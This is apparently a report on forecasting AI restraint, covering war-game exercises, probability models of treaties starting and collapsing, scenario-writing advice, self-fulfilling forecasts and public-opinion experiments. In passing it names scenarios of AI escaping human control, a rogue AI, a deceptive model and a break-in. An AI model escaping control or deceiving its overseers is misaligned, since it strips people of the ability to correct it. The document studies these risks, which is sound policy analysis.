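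*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on many more sessions, 43 games of an exercise called Intelligence Rising played over four years. It highlights that races are destabilising, that international cooperation is important for avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies and countries are difficult to reconcile.

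A small number of games can easily miss something players rarely do. If players agreed to a pause in one game out of five, the chance of seeing no pause would be 41 per cent in four games (0.8⁴) and less than 0.01 per cent in 43. But even 43 games can't establish the odds of a real pause, because the players have no elections to win or shareholders to satisfy, and the designers decide how dangerous the AI is.

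The format can also distort the results. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in the AI Futures Project's exercise. His article *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes 30-minute rounds that each represent a few months. Players acting as diplomats have half an hour to negotiate instead of months, which may make agreement look harder than it is. But no parliament has to ratify what they agree, which may make it look easier. Adler also admits that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be.

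These exercises are therefore better for finding obstacles and options than for estimating probabilities. For example, planners might learn from even a very artificial game that officials can't tell a rogue AI from a Chinese attack.

### Agreements that start and collapse

Restraint can start late or end early, so a forecaster can estimate the chance that it starts in a given year and, once it has started, the chance that it ends in a given year. An agreement with a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of lasting ten years, and is more likely than not to collapse within seven.

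The risk probably won't stay constant. It might rise as chips accumulate and better methods make secret projects cheaper. It might instead fall as inspectors gain experience and governments get used to the arrangement. The table compares four possibilities:

| Yearly risk of collapse | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| Starts at 5%, rises by 1 point a year | 70% | 37% | 4% |
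| Starts at 10%, rises by 2 points a year | 47% | 12% | Under 0.1% |
| Starts at 15%, falls by 1 point a year to 5%, then stays there | 50% | 33% | 20% |

Three of these agreements have roughly a one in three chance of lasting ten years, but their chances of lasting twenty range from 4 to 20 per cent. A single ten-year figure, such as the AI Futures Project's estimate of 50 per cent, is therefore of little use for judging longer periods. If the risk of collapse rises over time, countries should do their most important safety research early. If it falls, the first few years are the most dangerous, and it makes sense to spend heavily on inspections then.

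A forecaster can combine the chance of collapse with the chance that an agreement starts. Let s be the yearly chance that one starts when none is in force, and c the yearly chance that an existing one collapses. If countries can try again after a collapse, the chance that an agreement is in force after n years is

s/(s + c) × (1 − (1 − s − c)ⁿ)

If s is 8 per cent, the chance that a treaty is signed is 34 per cent within five years, 57 per cent within ten and 71 per cent within fifteen, which is close to the Metaculus forecasts. If c is 10 per cent, the chance that an agreement is in force is 28 per cent after five years, 38 per cent after ten and 42 per cent after fifteen, and it never exceeds 44 per cent. Someone could therefore expect the United States and China to sign a treaty by 2040 but expect none to be in force that year.

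On the same numbers, an agreement would be in force for an average of 2.7 of the first ten years. There is also a 43 per cent chance that no agreement starts in that time and AI isn't delayed at all, so a forecaster should give separate forecasts with and without an agreement rather than add 2.7 years to a single date.

The model treats the chance of an agreement as independent of AI progress, although a frightening new AI system could raise s, or could raise c if one country thought it was about to win. It also treats an agreement as either fully in force or gone, whereas the one in "Unstable Pause" erodes through an exception that both governments present as a way to build confidence. The inputs are also weak, since the 8 per cent figure comes from 19 people's forecasts about treaties that might only monitor AI. The model is still useful because it makes a forecaster's assumptions about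 politics explicit, so that other people can change them.

### The case against more branches

The drawback of each method is that it adds possible outcomes, which makes a forecast harder to argue with. If a forecast describes ten futures, almost anything that happens will resemble one of them. *AI 2027* has been influential partly because readers can follow it, find a step they disagree with and say why.

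Probabilities for long branching stories are also unreliable, because small errors multiply. Suppose a path to a lasting treaty has five steps, each with a 60 per cent chance if the previous ones have happened. The whole path has a chance of about 8 per cent. A forecaster who makes the fairly ordinary error of putting each step at 75 per cent will put the path at 24 per cent, three times too high. With 512 combinations, the average probability is 0.2 per cent, and forecasters can't reliably distinguish that from 0.4 per cent.

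This is a good reason not to attach a probability to every ending, but it is a weaker reason to write a single timeline than it may appear. A writer who leaves out a decision by Congress still assumes how Congress decides, and readers can't see that the outcome is uncertain.

A sensible compromise is to include only the few branches where a choice would greatly change what follows. The Centre for Future Generations did this when it merged variations that made no difference to policymakers. Forecasters can then directly estimate the probability of important events, such as any binding limit on training taking effect before 2030, without multiplying the probabilities along every path that leads to them.

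### What readers should be able to find in a scenario

Readers of any scenario about advanced AI should be able to find out who could limit it, what would prompt them to act, what levers they have, how long the limit would hold and what would happen when it ended. Three scenarios that include some restraint give very different answers:

| | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | "Unstable Pause" | *AI 2040* |
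|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acts** | A committee of officials and company leaders | The American and Chinese leaders | The American and Chinese governments |
| **What prompts them** | A leaked memo about a deceptive model | Nova's escape, then a company's warning | An election fought over AI |
| **Main lever** | Shutting down the model | A ban on releasing stronger models | Inspection of chips and data centres |
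| **How long it holds** | A few months | About two and a half years | About ten years |
| **What follows** | Superintelligence under American control | Renewed competition | Superintelligence after long safety research |

The event that prompts restraint in a scenario should be something people could observe. "Governments become alarmed" is too vague for a reader to know what to watch for. Sarma and colleagues suggest concrete signs that planners should revise their timelines, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. A scenario writer could use the same signs to mark when governments have to decide whether to act.

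A restraint also has to address the danger in question. In "Unstable Pause", the company had warned that people might lose control of a model during training, but the two leaders banned only public releases. They chose a limit they could verify, but it did not reduce the danger during training.

Scenarios without any restraint should also show who had the chance to stop, what they knew and why they went ahead, as the race ending of *AI 2027* does. If no government appears in a story, readers can't tell whether the writer thinks governments would fail to act or didn't consider them.

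Scenario writers should also describe the end of a limit in detail. If a treaty collapses in 2033, for example, the writer should say how many chips exist by then, who holds them, and whether anyone has a plan for the following month.

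## How belief in inevitability affects what happens

A forecast about AI can change what happens with AI, because the people who make the decisions can read it. If it convinces executives and officials that their rivals will race, they may race too and make it come true. It could also frighten them into slowing down, which may make it false.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

In 1948 Robert Merton, the sociologist who later studied simultaneous discoveries, coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". His best-known example, which Jedlička cites in discussing AI, is a bank run. Customers of a sound bank come to believe it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, so the bank runs out of cash and fails. Each customer acts sensibly given what the others are doing, and the failure seems to confirm their belief.

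Economic models can also help create what they describe, an effect sociologists call performativity. Donald MacKenzie studied the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, which give their holder the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. In the 1970s traders began using the formula to decide which options were too cheap or too expensive, and market prices moved closer to it. After the crash of 1987 prices fit the formula less well, so wide use of a model doesn't guarantee that the world will keep matching it.

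A forecast is self-defeating if it leads people to prevent what it predicts. Kennedy's 1963 warning about the spread of nuclear weapons may be an example, since fears like his helped to produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The warning looks like a bad forecast if judged only by how few countries have nuclear weapons today, but it may have had the effect Kennedy wanted.

It is hard to choose an honest probability for an event when publishing the forecast changes how likely the event is. Suppose a trusted forecaster publishes a probability f that AGI will arrive by 2035, and higher figures alarm governments into acting. If the real chance is then 0.9 − 0.5f, publishing 90 per cent lowers it to 45 per cent. Only a forecast of 60 per cent would still be correct after governments had reacted to it. Nobody knows how strongly real governments would react, so no forecaster could calculate this figure.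 A conditional forecast avoids the difficulty, because "90 per cent if governments do nothing" can be right even if it persuades them to act.

### How expecting a race can cause one

In a stag hunt, where the two sides can settle into either both holding back or both rushing, a small change in expectations can start a race. With the scores used earlier for Carlsmith's example, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 84 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose both governments believe a report that gives each country a 20 per cent chance of rushing. Each then thinks its rival is only 80 per cent likely to hold back, so both rush. The report would then look too optimistic, even though it caused the race. Real governments also have spies and diplomats, so a single report would rarely matter this much.

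Expectations affect investment first. *On Inevitability* describes an executive who believes superintelligence is coming soon regardless, and concludes that the company had better build it first and build it right. When that company orders more chips, its competitors can take the order as a sign that the race is on and place larger orders. Governments can reason the same way. At a Paris summit in February 2025, a leader who announced new AI investment across Europe said "We're in the race", but also called for global rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025).

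Opponents of domestic regulation also cite the expectation of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The paper argues that such talk has limited what American lawmakers attempt and has reduced international initiatives to unenforceable statements of principle.

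Officials who expect a race may be less willing to negotiate. At the Paris summit, Vice President Vance told other leaders that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's accord, which China, India and France accepted (Nover 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). Signing a statement of norms commits a government to little, so China's signature is weak evidence that it would accept real limits. But a country that refuses to sign even such a statement gives its rivals reason to doubt that it would accept anything stricter.

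American officials still describe AI as a race with China. In clips played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States must not lose the "AI arms race". Bessent has also called China overtaking the United States the "biggest risk" of AI, according to an article posted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). A large lead could put the United States in a good position to propose a joint slowdown, but Bessent treats it as something to protect.

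These statements do not show that the expectation of a race caused the policies. Cruz and Vance might oppose strict AI regulation even if China had no AI industry, and might mention China because it is their most persuasive argument. They may also have judged China correctly.

Part of the problem is that "race" can refer to different contests. Beall (2025) told a House committee that the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage and another towards superintelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), an episode of the podcast Interesting Times, that it is hard to call the contest a race at all because the two countries want such different things from AI. Officials who see the real commercial competition may assume that China is also racing towards superintelligence, and respond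 by racing towards it themselves.

### How a warning can lead to restraint

A warning can instead lead to restraint if readers believe it, but they also have to think that slowing down would reduce the danger and that enough other people would slow down too. Without that last belief, fear may only make them race harder, because a powerful and dangerous technology seems even worse in a rival's hands.

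Jedlička argues that the idea of a technological singularity could be self-defeating, because people who expect one may organise to stop it long before any machine is capable of it. He accepts that they might fail. Governments might ignore the warnings, or suppress the protests and come out of the conflict stronger.

The events of 2026 fit this path up to a point. Thousands of people had read detailed stories about AI escaping human control before company employees, and then their leaders, asked for ways to slow down. Amodei, who had called a slowdown untenable in January, came to support one. But his stated reasons were faster progress and the break-in at Hugging Face. That accident probably did more to change his mind than any scenario, although earlier warnings may have helped people recognise what it meant. The measurements available so far show no slowdown, so the warnings have not yet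 proved self-defeating.

### What Vance took from AI 2027

Vance's reaction to a takeoff scenario is the best documented of any senior politician's. He told Ross Douthat in a May 2025 New York Times podcast interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". He apparently meant *AI 2027*, since Kokotajlo had just been a guest.

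Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He also said that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped Pope Leo would.

One critic of *AI 2027* took this answer as proof that the scenario had failed. The critic argued that readers mostly saw the scenario as a warning about China, because so much of the plot depends on a Chinese rival stealing an American model and staying close behind. Another reader replied that American officials had talked about beating China for over a decade, and that getting a vice president not to dismiss a pause immediately was a remarkable success for a single piece of writing.

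The critic is right that a reader can accept the story's rivalry without accepting its forecast. In the same interview, Vance expected AI mainly to make workers more productive, as cash machines did for bank tellers, whereas in the scenario AI rapidly replaces human labour. He did worry about teenagers attached to chatbots and about a world with no cybersecurity. Kokotajlo and colleagues had written that they were not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hoped their story would not come true, but they couldn't control which parts of it readers would remember.

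The scenario can't have caused Vance's interest in competition, however, because he gave his Paris speech two months before it appeared. His answer to Douthat also leaves more room for restraint than a flat refusal would. He objected that China might keep going, and a pause that American inspectors could verify in China would meet much of that objection.

He has not moved much closer to supporting a pause since then. In Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*, he tells the broadcaster Glenn Beck that keeping America's lead over China is critical. In September 2026 he called some uses of AI, such as marital advice, "kind of satanic", but Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) notes that he has continued to argue against "excessive regulation".

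### Experiments on public opinion

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether telling people that AI is inevitable changes their support for regulating it. The closest is a study by political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). In March 2024, they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 and 2060 respectively, and a control group received no date.

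The forecast dates barely changed people's support for government responses such as retraining and a universal basic income. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing jobs, perhaps because people found it more believable than the earlier dates. Shorter timelines may therefore not automatically produce public pressure. But Menon and Zhang varied the forecast date and never told anyone that AI's arrival was unavoidable. They also asked about jobs, and people might react differently to a danger that could kill them.

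Other messages do change opinions. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports experiments in which reading about deceptive uses of AI in elections made people significantly more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use. Among people who had not read about these uses, 39 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats already supported a stop. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta tested messages about AI and the environment on 2,142 Americans. Positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies.

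Together these results suggest that people respond more to what AI does, good or bad, than to a date. That is only a guess, since the experiments used different questions and participants.

Making AI a partisan issue may weaken public pressure. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people.

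Vivid stories can also distract people from the issue they are meant to illustrate. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports experiments in which participants wrote a personalised story with an AI system about a policy's consequences. The stories made distant risks feel closer, but in comments about what had gone wrong in one study, 13 per cent described focusing on a character's personal predicament instead of on science funding, the policy in question. Vance's answer may be a similar case, with the rival in the story more memorable than the problem of controlling AI.

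A minority of Americans accept the strongest warnings about AI. YouGov (2026) found that 22 per cent agreed with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, while 54 per cent agreed with Sam Altman that AI will change jobs as earlier technologies did.

Researchers could easily test the effect of believing that AGI is inevitable directly. They could tell one random group that AGI will probably arrive by 2035 whatever governments do, and another that it will probably arrive by 2035 unless governments limit it. They should then ask both groups whether they want a treaty and whether they think it would work. Someone who hears that AGI is inevitable might want a treaty just as much but see no point in campaigning for one, and researchers would miss that if they asked only about support.

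### Who gains from calling AI inevitable

Critics say that calling AI inevitable serves the people who profit from it. If AI will come regardless, a company bears less blame for building it, lawmakers have less reason to restrict it, and investors who stay out are missing a market that is sure to exist. Jedlička thinks vested interests, mostly financial ones, heavily influence the debate and encourage motivated reasoning.

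Critics writing on Transforming Society, a blog from Bristol University Press, want people to overcome "the inevitability narrative". The European Union plans to triple its data-processing capacity within five to seven years, and they fear it may discard its own rules to keep up in a global race. They doubt that regulation will be enough and raise the possibility of direct action.

Industry witnesses gave a good example of what these critics mean when they told the US Senate that AI development was unavoidable and that laws to limit its spread were therefore undesirable. But a sincere forecast doesn't become false because someone gains from it. A company that sells flood insurance gains from flood forecasts, but the forecasts may still be correct. Leaders of AI companies have recently predicted AI's progress better than the public has, even though they benefit from high expectations.

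Pointing to a speaker's self-interest also can't settle whether AI can be stopped, because the same motive could lie behind opposite statements. Critics suspected AI companies of self-interest when their leaders said nobody could stop AI, and David Sacks suspected Anthropic of it when Amodei asked for limits.

The critics' argument is stronger when the forecast is about what companies will do. An executive who predicts that nobody will slow down is partly describing a decision they help make. Listeners can reasonably ask what the company would do if its competitors agreed to stop, and treat the answer as a commitment.

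### Likely and settled

Denying that transformative AI is likely would be a poor way to prevent a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose a government has good reason to put the chance of transformative AI by 2035 at 80 per cent, but says little for fear of encouraging a race. Hospitals and banks would have less time to strengthen their defences against AI-assisted attacks, and workers less time to plan. If the public later learned that officials had hidden their real estimate, it would have less reason to believe the next one.

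In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) writes that AGI is "not inevitable", but grants that competition makes it very difficult for any company or country to stop alone. He points out that training powerful AI is so hard and expensive that, in one sense, not doing it is easy. He thinks governments would have to stop the companies and then agree to stop one another.

The difference between "very likely" and "certain" matters most when new evidence appears. Suppose one person puts the chance that the United States and China will not limit AI before 2035 at 95 per cent, and another puts it at 100. The two countries then admit each other's inspectors to some data centres, a step that is ten times as likely if they are going to limit AI by then as if they are not. The first person should lower the estimate to about 66 per cent. The second can't lower it, because no evidence can change a probability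 of 100 per cent, so that person would see no reason to build on the inspections.

A government that thinks transformative AI is likely but not inevitable can prepare for it and still try to limit it, although some preparations make limiting it harder. Better cyber defences are useful with or without a limit. New data centres may also be useful, but they give a country more chips to race with if talks on a limit fail, and they add to the number of businesses that would lose money under one.
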